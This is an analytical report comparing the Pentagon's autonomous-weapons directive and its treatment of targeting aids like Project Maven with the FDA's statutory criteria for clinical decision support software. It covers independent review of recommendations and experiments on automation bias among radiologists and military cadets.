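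Palantir is right that a pilot or a gun crew still has to fire, and may refuse, but the directive's definitions do not depend on who releases the munition. The functions they list for semi-autonomous weapons include identifying potential targets and pointing them out to operators, which Maven does every day. Maven also sends fire orders to artillery units automatically once a commander has approved a strike. However, the directive lists these as functions a weapon system may perform, so performing them does not by itself make a program a weapon system. If all related equipment counted as part of a weapon system, the satellites and the office network might count too. Maven seems closest to a weapon system when it pairs a target with a launcher and transmits the order, and furthest from one when it displays a map.

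Donahue's answer would have a more limited effect than it first appears. If Maven were a weapon system, it would count as semi-autonomous as long as operators selected the targets, so it would skip senior review at the first box of the flow chart. It would become subject to the ordinary requirements, including realistic testing, legal review, an understandable interface and certified training for operators. The training requirement is close to what Probasco wants.

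Those duties could also delay urgent improvements. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's image-recognition models performed poorly with snow and tanks. US staff called their cloud suppliers for better models and had the algorithms retrained overnight, as Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast. A weapon system needs "appropriate" testing after every change. If that requirement had applied to Maven, commanders might have had to keep using a model they knew was poor while they waited for a better one, depending on how they interpreted "appropriate".

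Maven has spent most of its life so far outside the official acquisition program system, a status that a Pentagon memo scheduled to change by the end of September 2026. That history would not exempt it from the directive's duties, because the directive defines fielding as placing a weapon system into operational use by any route, including as a prototype. A tool that troops use to plan real strikes could not avoid the duties by remaining an experiment.

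Maven can also take over much more work without its status changing. In an interview published as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson drew on her reporting from 2023 and 2024 to describe the decision cycle that Maven's builders used. People were originally involved at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three, and at one of the points the human role was becoming supervisory. A person still made the final decision to strike, which is the only point that matters under the directive's test. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary when Project Maven began, told Manson that he thought of autonomy as having two forms. Autonomy "on the move" means drones and robots, while autonomy "at rest" means a system that finds targets and matches them with weapons, as Maven now does. Work's idea of autonomy therefore included a kind of software that the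 directive covers only if it is part of a weapon.

### What counts as human judgment

The directive requires less of the operator than officials often suggest, even for the weapons it covers. The Defense Department official who told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop attributed this to the directive. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, counts the belief that the directive requires a human in the loop among three myths about the policy. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The other two myths are that the directive bans some autonomous weapons and that it restricts research, prototyping and experiments. The directive's text supports him on all three points.

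Horowitz wants officials to stop using "loop" terms such as "human in the loop", because they imply continuous supervision that even existing guided weapons lack. He takes "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean that a person makes an informed decision before force is used, and that someone is accountable for it. That decision can come well before any particular target appears. If more missiles approach a ship than its crew can handle, an operator can switch the Navy's Phalanx gun to automatic mode. Horowitz considers the commander's authorization and the operator's decision to switch modes to be the required human judgment. He would say the same of a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to hunt enemy bombers.

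By this standard, an officer who approves each nomination is more closely involved than the policy requires, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. The standard is weakest on whether that approval is informed. The directive's interface rules are meant to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets", but they cover only what the machine is doing, what it will do next, and how to turn it on and off. They do not require the screen to show why the software identified a building as a command post, so a pilot may know exactly what a missile will do but very little about the building it will hit.

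Manson told Bateman that the phrase is vague and implies supervision more than decision-making, and that the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic came down partly to the word "appropriate". The vagueness is deliberate. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. This is sensible for a policy that covers both a ship's gun and a ground robot, but it leaves outsiders almost no way to show that a given level was too low.

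Horowitz does not think the directive is a burden, because in his account it collects requirements that every weapon must already meet and adds a simple checklist for senior review. He is defending his own office's work, but the directive does cite older policies on testing and legal review for most of its requirements. If he is right, classification as a weapon system matters even more, because software outside that category may be exempt from the older weapons rules as well as the directive.

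He also thinks that some tasks suit autonomous weapons better than others. He writes that it is easier to imagine algorithms that accurately target enemy ships or planes than ones that judge whether a person is a combatant. Case C makes that harder judgment, but it does so as a recommendation and in separate software, so it would not have to pass any of the tests the directive sets for a weapon aimed at ships.

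### The overdue update

NSPM-11's September deadline for updating the directive has passed, and no new text is public, but the administration has continued to work on autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the early fall, and an internal memo has now set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

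The White House memorandum gives little detail about what the new text should contain. The update must account for fast-changing AI capabilities, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes both removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and rigorously testing AI across national security agencies, and either aim could shape the revision. The instruction refers to "AI systems", a broader category than weapon systems, but the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. One House proposal would widen the directive's scope by law.

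In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Horowitz writes that an update to the directive was already expected and makes sense given the pace of change, though its value depends on its substance, which was unknown. He suggests that a clearer text would help, since the public now scrutinizes a document meant for internal use. He told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, doubted that any such policy could last, saying new inventions might make one outdated within six months. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what was shaping the revision and had received no reply when NOTUS published its report.

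Other parts of NSPM-11 may affect targeting aids sooner than the directive does. The memorandum called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and for standard methods of testing such AI within 120 days. Neither instruction is limited to weapons, so both could apply to a program like Maven even if no one has decided whether it is a weapon. A testing requirement is weaker than a review in which named officials can refuse approval, and the memorandum sets up no such review for targeting aids. It also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the rules may never become public.

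Other policies cover AI in general, so their scope doesn't depend on what counts as a weapon system. The British Ministry of Defence's main AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to the ministry's use of AI in general. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is also broad. It includes generating recommendations among the things AI can do, so it covers software like the detector, the ranker and the planner in cases B to D. But the declaration is not legally binding and each government decides how to carry it out, so the directive still governs the Pentagon's weapons.

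## How US law separates clinical advice from medical devices

Under the Pentagon's directive, the developers of a targeting aid have no duties until someone concludes that the program is part of a weapon system. American medical law, by contrast, treats software as a device by default if its maker offers it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can regulate that software unless it fits an exclusion that Congress wrote into the law. The exclusion for clinical advice has four criteria, and a program that fails any of them is a device.

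### What Congress wrote

The U.S. Congress's *114th Congress Public Law 255*, better known as the 21st Century Cures Act, became law on December 13, 2016. It added a new section, 520(o), to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main federal law on medical devices. The section took five kinds of software out of the definition of a device. Four of them are fairly mundane: hospital administration, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, and the storage and display of test results. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is advice to clinicians. The FDA divides that provision into four criteria:

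1. The function must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
2. It must display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
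4. It must enable the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, the intent being that the professional does not rely primarily on any of them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The statute puts all four criteria in one long sentence, with criterion 1 as an exception that begins with "unless" and the other three joined by "and". Software must therefore meet all four to be exempt. A program that reads X-rays is not exempt even if it gives clear reasons for its output, and a program that uses only written records must still give reasons.

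The test applies to each function of a product separately. If a hospital's records system both lists treatment guidelines and interprets heart tracings, the FDA cannot regulate the guideline function, but it may consider how that function affects the safety of the heart-tracing function.

All four criteria depend on intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers a product. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives the example of a program that transcribes a doctor's notes, which would probably fall outside FDA oversight. If the same program also suggested diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also depends on intention, but it considers how the military intends to use the weapon.

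Another bill in Congress, S. 1101, had a looser version of criterion 4. It would have exempted software as long as the professional was not supposed to "rely solely" on it. That would have disqualified very little software, since almost any doctor also looks at the patient. The enacted text uses "rely primarily" instead, so a program can fail the test even if its users also consult something else.

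Software that meets the four criteria can still lose its exemption if its advice is dangerous enough, even when a doctor can check that advice. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who heads the FDA's parent department, can return a software function to device status after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the function failed, how far the function is meant to support a professional's judgment, whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice, and who will use the function and where. The secretary must then publish the finding and its evidence, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and issue a final order. The FDA also keeps its authority over any software that meets the criteria for the highest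 risk class of device.

The act also requires the department to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software, which no regulator reviews. The directive does not require similar information about software outside its scope.

### Images, information and recommendations

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets the criteria. Guidance does not bind the FDA or the public, but developers have an obvious reason to follow it.

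Under Criterion 1, exempt software cannot process raw data such as medical images and signals. Medical images include scans, X-rays and pathology slides, as well as pictures taken for another purpose if software processes them for a medical one. Signals include the electrical activity that an electrocardiogram (ECG) records and the chemical response that a laboratory instrument turns into a test result. Software fails the criterion if it sharpens an image, measures a nodule or detects a heart rate from an ECG, even if it offers no diagnosis.

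A "pattern" is harder to define. The FDA uses the term for repeated measurements of a signal, and it acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. A glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Between these extremes, the agency relies on examples. Software may use a lung patient's average daily steps to suggest follow-up options, but it may not use hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to look for signs that a patient is getting worse. Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats also count as a pattern, even if they are already in the patient's record and the program only recommends more tests.

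Under criterion 2, exempt software may instead use medical information about a patient, which is roughly the kind of information clinicians exchange when they discuss a case, such as symptoms, a blood pressure reading, a laboratory result or a discharge summary. Well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Results from a legally marketed device generally qualify too, if staff used the device according to its labeling. Together, the first two criteria mean that exempt software may not analyze a mammogram but may use a radiologist's report that the mammogram shows a suspicious lesion.

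Criterion 3 requires that the software's advice go to a health care professional. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists and technologists as professionals, as well as doctors. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. Software for professionals may inform or influence a decision, but it must not "replace or direct" their judgment. A list of options meets the criterion, whether or not it is ranked. In the FDA's example, a program takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and gives the clinician a prioritized list of treatments. A program that produces one specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not meet the criterion.

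The FDA seems to reason that a list leaves the doctor something to decide. It does, but a ranked list can steer a busy doctor nearly as firmly as a single answer if the doctor usually takes the first entry. Under the FDA's reading, criterion 3 concerns the form of the output, so it doesn't cover this effect. Criterion 4 covers whether the doctor is able to question the top entry, and the FDA also uses it to exclude software for urgent decisions.

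### Nine years of changing guidance

The statute's wording on clinical advice has not changed, but the FDA has issued four main versions of its guidance on it. The first, a draft titled *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), appeared a year after the act and dealt with software for patients as well as clinicians. In September 2019 the FDA announced a revised draft, which included a middle category between exempt software and software the agency meant to oversee. Products in this category were legally devices, but the FDA did not intend to enforce the rules against them because, based on its understanding at the time, they posed so little risk.

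The final version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was stricter. According to the National Law Review, it eliminated the middle category and left decision support for patients and caregivers out of its scope. It also tightened criterion 3, so that a program that gave the user "a single, specific, selected output or solution" was now a device, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). So was a program that gave a patient's probability of having a disease or reported that the patient "may exhibit signs" of it. Healthcare Dive reported that this brought several risk-scoring tools under FDA oversight, including software that predicts sepsis or stroke.

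Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA had based this partly on the statute's use of the plural "recommendations". On that reading, software that offers one answer does not provide recommendations. The plural is weak support for this, because in ordinary English a doctor who suggests a single drug to a colleague has made a recommendation. The FDA's better argument is that Congress wanted to exempt software that supports a decision, and a program that gives a finished diagnosis may come close to making the decision.

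In its revision of January 6, 2026, the FDA still holds that software producing a single output fails criterion 3, but it now intends not to regulate such software in certain cases. The agency also removed the 2022 passages about risk scores and single outputs, and it relaxed its account of criterion 2, which had covered only information that clinicians "normally" communicate to each other or to patients. Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner, said in a video that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for revisions of this size.

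The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the pages on criterion 3. The January 6 revision had moved that subject to criterion 4. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation to developers, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency no longer counts under criterion 3 but still does under criterion 4.

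Gonzalez and Newberger see little practical difference between placing urgency under criterion 3 or criterion 4, since failing either makes software a device. But the FDA's new tolerance applies only to software that fails criterion 3 and passes the rest. Because urgency now falls under criterion 4, a developer can't argue that the tolerance covers urgent software, as it could have if urgency had remained solely a matter of criterion 3.

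### A single recommendation

The 2026 policy covers software that gives one specific output where "only one option is clinically appropriate", if it meets the other criteria. The FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" for this software, meaning it does not intend to enforce device law requirements. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon.

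Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) notes that the meaning of "clinically appropriate" remains an open question because the FDA does not define it. The FDA also words the condition in two different ways. When it states the policy, it requires that only one option be appropriate, which is a fact about the patient. When it introduces its examples, it refers to software that provides "only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", which could mean merely that the program gives one answer and the answer is acceptable.

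The antibiotic example fits the second reading better, since more than one drug is often a reasonable choice for an infection. The first reading fits another example, in which a program gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the first reading is awkwardly circular, because the program itself would have to determine that no other option is reasonable, and that is one of the things the doctor would most want to check.

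Enforcement discretion does not exempt software from device law. Congress has said that exempt clinical software is not a device, but in the FDA's view software that gives a single recommendation still is one, and its maker depends on a policy that the agency can change. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA could have given developers the same result by reading criterion 3 more generously, but that discretion leaves it free to change its mind. Covington therefore advises companies to consider whether the policy will last across administrations before basing long-term investments on it. A change would have precedent, since the middle category in the 2019 draft was gone three years later.

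The FDA can also reinterpret the criteria for exempt software, as it did in 2022, though a developer can then argue that the statute protects its product, as critics of the 2022 guidance did. To regulate software that meets all four criteria as a device, the government must find that the software is likely to cause serious harm and publish that finding. But it can end enforcement discretion by issuing new guidance.

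### Two programs for a radiologist

A pair of FDA examples shows how the criteria, the exemption and enforcement discretion work together. In the first, a radiologist looks at a scan and records the clinical findings. The software uses those findings to draft a summary for the patient's report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A professional is supposed to review, revise and finalize the text.

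This program passes criterion 1 because the radiologist, not the software, has interpreted the image. It passes criterion 2 because a radiologist's findings are medical information and the guidelines are an accepted source. In this example, the FDA assumes that the professional can review the basis for the recommendation. But the program fails criterion 3 because it gives one specific diagnosis, and Faruq and Deoras confirm that this is the only criterion it fails. It is therefore a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it.

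The second version also analyzes the image to generate the findings or make measurements, so it fails criterion 1. Enforcement discretion no longer applies because the policy covers only failures of criterion 3, and the FDA intends to oversee the software as a device. The report that reaches the patient's doctor could be identical, and a professional has to approve it in both versions. But in the first version a person examined the scan before the software did anything, while in the second the software may be the first to find or miss the tumor.

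A third program in the guidance uses a patient's age, sex and radiology report showing low bone density and small fractures in the neck to offer several follow-up options, such as repeat scans or referral to a specialist. It is exempt if it meets criterion 4.

| | Several follow-up options from a radiologist's report | One recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | The same diagnosis, with the software also analyzing the image |
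|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Meets all four | Fails criterion 3 only | Fails criterion 1 |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device | Device |
| What the FDA does | Has no device rules to enforce | Does not intend to enforce the rules | Oversees it |
| What it would take to tighten control | A published finding of likely serious harm, public comment and a final order | New guidance | The rules already apply |

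The last program would still be a device even if it showed the doctor the scan, outlined the tumor and explained every measurement, because independent review is not the law's only test. Congress left long-standing oversight in place for software that analyzes medical images and signals, however well the doctor can check the result. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, radiology accounted for 77 percent of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, and this policy may partly explain that share.

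### What device status brings

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Registration, quality management and reporting duties apply to all three, but the class largely determines what a maker must show before selling the product.

The usual route for AI is a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the act. In it, the maker argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service lists the points of comparison as intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. A new kind of device may have no equivalent on sale. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can submit a "de novo" request, which asks the FDA to classify the device. Class III devices go through premarket approval, the route that calls for clinical evidence.

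A 510(k) comparison is informative if the earlier product was a good match and its makers tested it well. Equivalence may mean less than the word suggests if the new software does something slightly different.

The system also handles changing software poorly, because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. In 2022 Congress authorized plans that let a maker change its software without another review. Each plan describes in advance the intended changes and how the maker will assess them, and the FDA issued guidance in August 2025 on what AI plans should contain. Such a plan would suit a problem like Maven's in Ukraine, where staff had to retrain poor image models overnight, but only if the developers had foreseen the need.

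Adverse event reports are the main source of information about a device after it goes on sale. They depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the device, which is difficult if the software's mistake was to leave a patient off a list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA asked the public in September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and Congress recently ordered the agency to assess whether it needs more legal authority to monitor them after deployment.

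As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI. In March, however, it gave breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices not yet on the market, to an app for patients from RecovryAI. A developer of a language-model tool for doctors therefore has no authorized product of the same kind to compare it with, which makes the boundary of the exemption more important. The developer usually makes the first judgment about whether the product is a device at all, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this can be difficult.

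### Too strict or too lenient

The Federation of American Hospitals (2020) complained that a draft of the FDA's guidance had strayed from the language of the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the final 2022 version added conditions to criterion 3 that are "found nowhere in the statutory language". The chairman of the Senate health committee has also criticized the 2022 approach, according to Covington.

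The FDA received two sets of objections as citizen petitions, which are formal requests for the agency to act. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, filed the first in February 2023 and asked the agency to withdraw the guidance. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports the coalition's main argument that, if software is transparent enough for doctors to reach their own conclusions, any mistake is a matter of medical practice for the state boards that oversee doctors, not for the FDA. The coalition had lobbied Congress for the statutory exemption, so it knew the history well, but it also had a commercial interest in reading the exemption broadly.

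The coalition wanted the FDA to accept that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that an urgent decision does not automatically make software a device, MedTech Dive reported. In its 2026 revision, the FDA granted much of the first request, through enforcement discretion, but none of the second. But industry was not united. Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which is developing algorithms for heart conditions, were among the organizations that found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful.

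Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed the second petition in July 2023. She argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* (McCarty, 2023). Her objection goes further than the coalition's because, if advice from software counts as protected speech, the Constitution might limit how far even Congress could regulate it.

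In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, makes the most developed case that the agency became too strict. He argues that AI is most useful when it combines many kinds of information from a patient's electronic record. Under the 2022 guidance, this ability alone could make the software a device, and perhaps the whole records system too. Developers of records systems had already left out analytical features to avoid this. Gottlieb wants the FDA to look at how software presents its analysis instead of trying to predict how doctors will use it. Under his proposal, makers could sell tools that met design and validation standards, and the agency would then use real-world evidence to check whether medical decisions improved.

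The proposal is partly persuasive, because a rule that penalizes software for using more of the relevant evidence can make patients less safe. A doctor without the software may miss something in a long record. But the proposal depends on monitoring after sale, which is the weaker part of the present system. It also sets aside how doctors use the advice, although the statute refers to whether they are meant to "rely primarily" on it. Gottlieb cites an experiment in which the chatbot GPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, but access to it did not significantly improve their decisions. Gottlieb blames this partly on the chatbot's separation from the patient record. The result is also a reason to study the doctor and the software together.

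Others worry that too much software escapes review. In February 2025, Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, that the FDA should oversee all AI tools used in health care. He argued that too little is known about how AI interacts with medical decisions, and that AI companies should welcome regulation with few exemptions because it would build confidence in their products. That October, a report in the Journal of the American Medical Association also recommended expanded FDA oversight, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). Three months later, the FDA instead moved to reduce oversight.

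Even Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device makers, ask whether the 2026 revision put innovation ahead of patient safety, though they agree that the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. Enforcement discretion makes this more pressing, because the FDA will not normally see the validation data for a product if it has chosen not to enforce its requirements.

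Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects the changes to allow wider use of generative AI in diagnosis. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji worries that more decision support could increase automation bias, and that new clinicians who rely on it for routine tasks could lose skills or never acquire them. Ranji also suggests that software giving fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients may no longer count as a device. That is probably too broad for urgent decisions, since the FDA still lists stroke and sepsis alerts as examples of devices.

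NarxCare, a tool that gives clinicians proprietary scores of patients' risk of opioid misuse, is an example of lenient treatment. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, a 2026 article, notes that the tool has not gone through FDA premarket review and cites mounting reports that patients have been denied pain treatment because of their scores. These reports do not establish how often the scores are wrong, or how often a doctor would have refused treatment anyway. The article also doubts that clinicians can review the basis for a score. If they cannot, NarxCare does not meet criterion 4, and it has avoided review more because of how regulators have applied the law than because of the exemption Congress wrote.

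## Independent review of a recommendation

Criterion 4, which NarxCare may not meet, depends on independent review, in which users examine the basis for a recommendation themselves. The FDA expects doctors to rely on their own judgment and not primarily on the software. They may well agree with the software, but they should be able to examine the reasons for its recommendation first.

Approving a recommendation is different from reviewing it, because an officer can approve it without examining anything. The power to override the system does not replace review either, because an officer needs a reason to override a recommendation, and a label and a score do not provide one. Officers can learn from general training what a program does well and when it tends to fail, but not whether a particular building is a school.

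### What the FDA expects a doctor to see

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting criterion 4. Developers may take another approach if it also enables independent review.

1. State the program's purpose, its intended user and the patients it is for. (The FDA does not accept urgent decisions as a purpose here, because the user is unlikely to have time for a review.)
2. Identify the medical information the program needs, how staff should obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
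3. Describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the method. This includes the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether those results apply to their own patients.
4. Show the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

Developers can put the first three in the product's documentation, but the fourth has to be in the program's output. The FDA expects a plain-language account however complex the software is, even if the method is a trade secret. It also warns against information overload and advises developers to prioritize the information that matters most for the decision.

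The FDA's examples of software that passes include a program for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record and lists treatment options from clinical practice guidelines. The decision is not urgent, and the intended users have the time and training to understand the guidelines. The program names its inputs and the guidelines it uses, and the guidelines describe the studies behind them. It also shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information is missing. A doctor who doubts one of the options can open the guideline and check the match by hand.

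A program for depression does much of what independent review requires, but still fails. It ranks authorized treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for results relevant to the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The decision is again not urgent, and the doctor can see which information the program took from the record. But the program does not supply the full reports of the studies, identify the ones that best matched the patient, or identify other considerations such as the warnings on a drug's label. The doctor therefore has no way to check how the program got from the patient's information to its ranking.

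The FDA's third example, a program for cancer drugs, works in almost the same way as the depression program but passes the test for independent review. The cancer program supplies the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, explains the ranking, points out the closest matches and includes the drug warnings. The two programs could use the same ranking method, so the legal difference between them is the information the doctor receives.

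A fourth example, a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, is closer to the programs that militaries use because its developers trained it on past cases instead of writing guidelines into it. They tell doctors that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and how well it performed overall. Despite the large training set and good average performance, the program fails the test for independent review because doctors cannot tell exactly which information it considered, whether the developers tested it on data separate from the training data, or which factors most influenced the advice for a particular patient.

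The medical software rules concern whether a doctor can independently review a recommendation. The statute refers to software "intended for the purpose of enabling" that review, and the FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their design works. Neither requires developers to measure how often doctors catch the software's mistakes.

### What an officer would need to see

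The table applies the FDA's four recommendations to case C, the program that scores people by patterns in their communications data.

| Recommendation | Kidney program | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and user | Treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, for clinicians who can understand the guidelines | The armed group and area the program covers, the officers who may use it, and the decisions it is unsuitable for |
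| Inputs | Diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics | The phone, contact and location records it used, their dates, and how analysts linked the phone to this person |
| Method and validation | Named guidelines and the studies behind them | How the developers decided who counted as a member of the group, and the error rate among people outside the training data, including journalists, aid workers and fighters' relatives |
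| Individual case | How the patient matches the criteria for each treatment, and what is missing | The calls, contacts or journeys that raised the score, any evidence against it, and gaps such as weeks when someone else may have had the phone |

A name with a score of 87 beside it meets none of these requirements. Suppose the score is high because a man called three known fighters eleven times in a month. An officer needs to see those calls to investigate whether he is the fighters' commander, their brother or their doctor. With only the score, the officer can do no more than accept or distrust it.

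The officer would also need access to the underlying records, just as the doctor needs the full study reports. That may be difficult if one of the records is an intercepted call from a secret source. An analyst could summarize the call, but the officer would then rely on the analyst's reading of it.

Military specialists have called for much the same information. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports on a panel at an international summit on military AI in The Hague, where Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that users should cross-check information so that they do not rely solely on the machine. He said they should also understand its limits well enough to challenge it, and have enough time and relevant information to make the judgments the law requires. "Solely" is a weaker standard than "primarily", which Congress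 chose instead, but Davison's other conditions are close to criterion 4.

Davison added that an algorithm's output is never the same as a legal judgment. Detecting a weapon in someone's hands does not establish that attacking that person would be lawful at that moment. The officer in case C would therefore have to review more than the score. Even if the man is a fighter, the officer has to consider who else is in the house.

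Another panelist, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska, objected to the idea that a human judges the situation independently. She argued that once people make decisions with software, it becomes impossible to separate the software's influence from their own. Her objection is strong in case C, where the officer would never have thought about this man if the program had not nominated him. But criterion 4 requires only that the user be able to examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion, which is possible even if the software chose the subject.

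### What the directive requires instead

For software that is part of a weapon, the Department of Defense's rules on transparency, operator training and understandable interfaces resemble the first three recommendations. The training must also cover the system's limits, including its limits when an enemy interferes with it.

The fourth recommendation has no clear counterpart. An officer could learn from training that an image detector performs badly in snow, and from the interface that it is working normally. But the officer would not learn from either that snow covered half of the vehicle the detector just marked as a missile launcher. The text does not clearly require an explanation of each nomination to the approving officer, though a demanding program manager could read "explainable by relevant personnel" that way.

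The department's AI ethical principles have the same limitation, though they also cover software outside the directive. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Someone could meet this requirement without knowing anything about the man with a score of 87.

The directive is stricter than criterion 4 in one respect, because senior review before fielding requires a demonstration that the interface and training allow appropriate human judgment. By contrast, the maker of a clinical program can decide for itself that doctors can review the advice. If the maker is right, the law requires no test with doctors.

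### Do people who can review actually do so?

Criterion 4 is a useful safeguard only if users review the software's recommendations independently. The FDA recognizes that automation bias can keep them from doing so, leading them to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act when the software gives no prompt (an error of omission). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary on the 2026 guidance, points out that the FDA supports this concern with a single aerospace paper from 2004. Cooley is right that this is thin support for a rule about doctors, but researchers have since run experiments on doctors.

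The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced.

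These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and the training to read it, yet most of the time they still gave a wrong rating. No AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people responded to advice they believed came from a machine. Advances in AI since 2023 therefore do not overturn the result, although doctors who have since seen chatbots make mistakes might be warier. The suggestions were also all correct at first and then wrong 30 percent of the time, which is a harsher test than most products in use would present.

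Research on military tasks is scarcer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a randomly correct or incorrect recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20 percent among people with the least AI background, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

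But switching can be the right choice, depending on the advice, so these rates do not measure errors. The participants also did barely better than guessing in practice rounds without time pressure, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets averaged 77 percent in practice, and the comparison group 52 percent. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These rates include trials in which the advice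 was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

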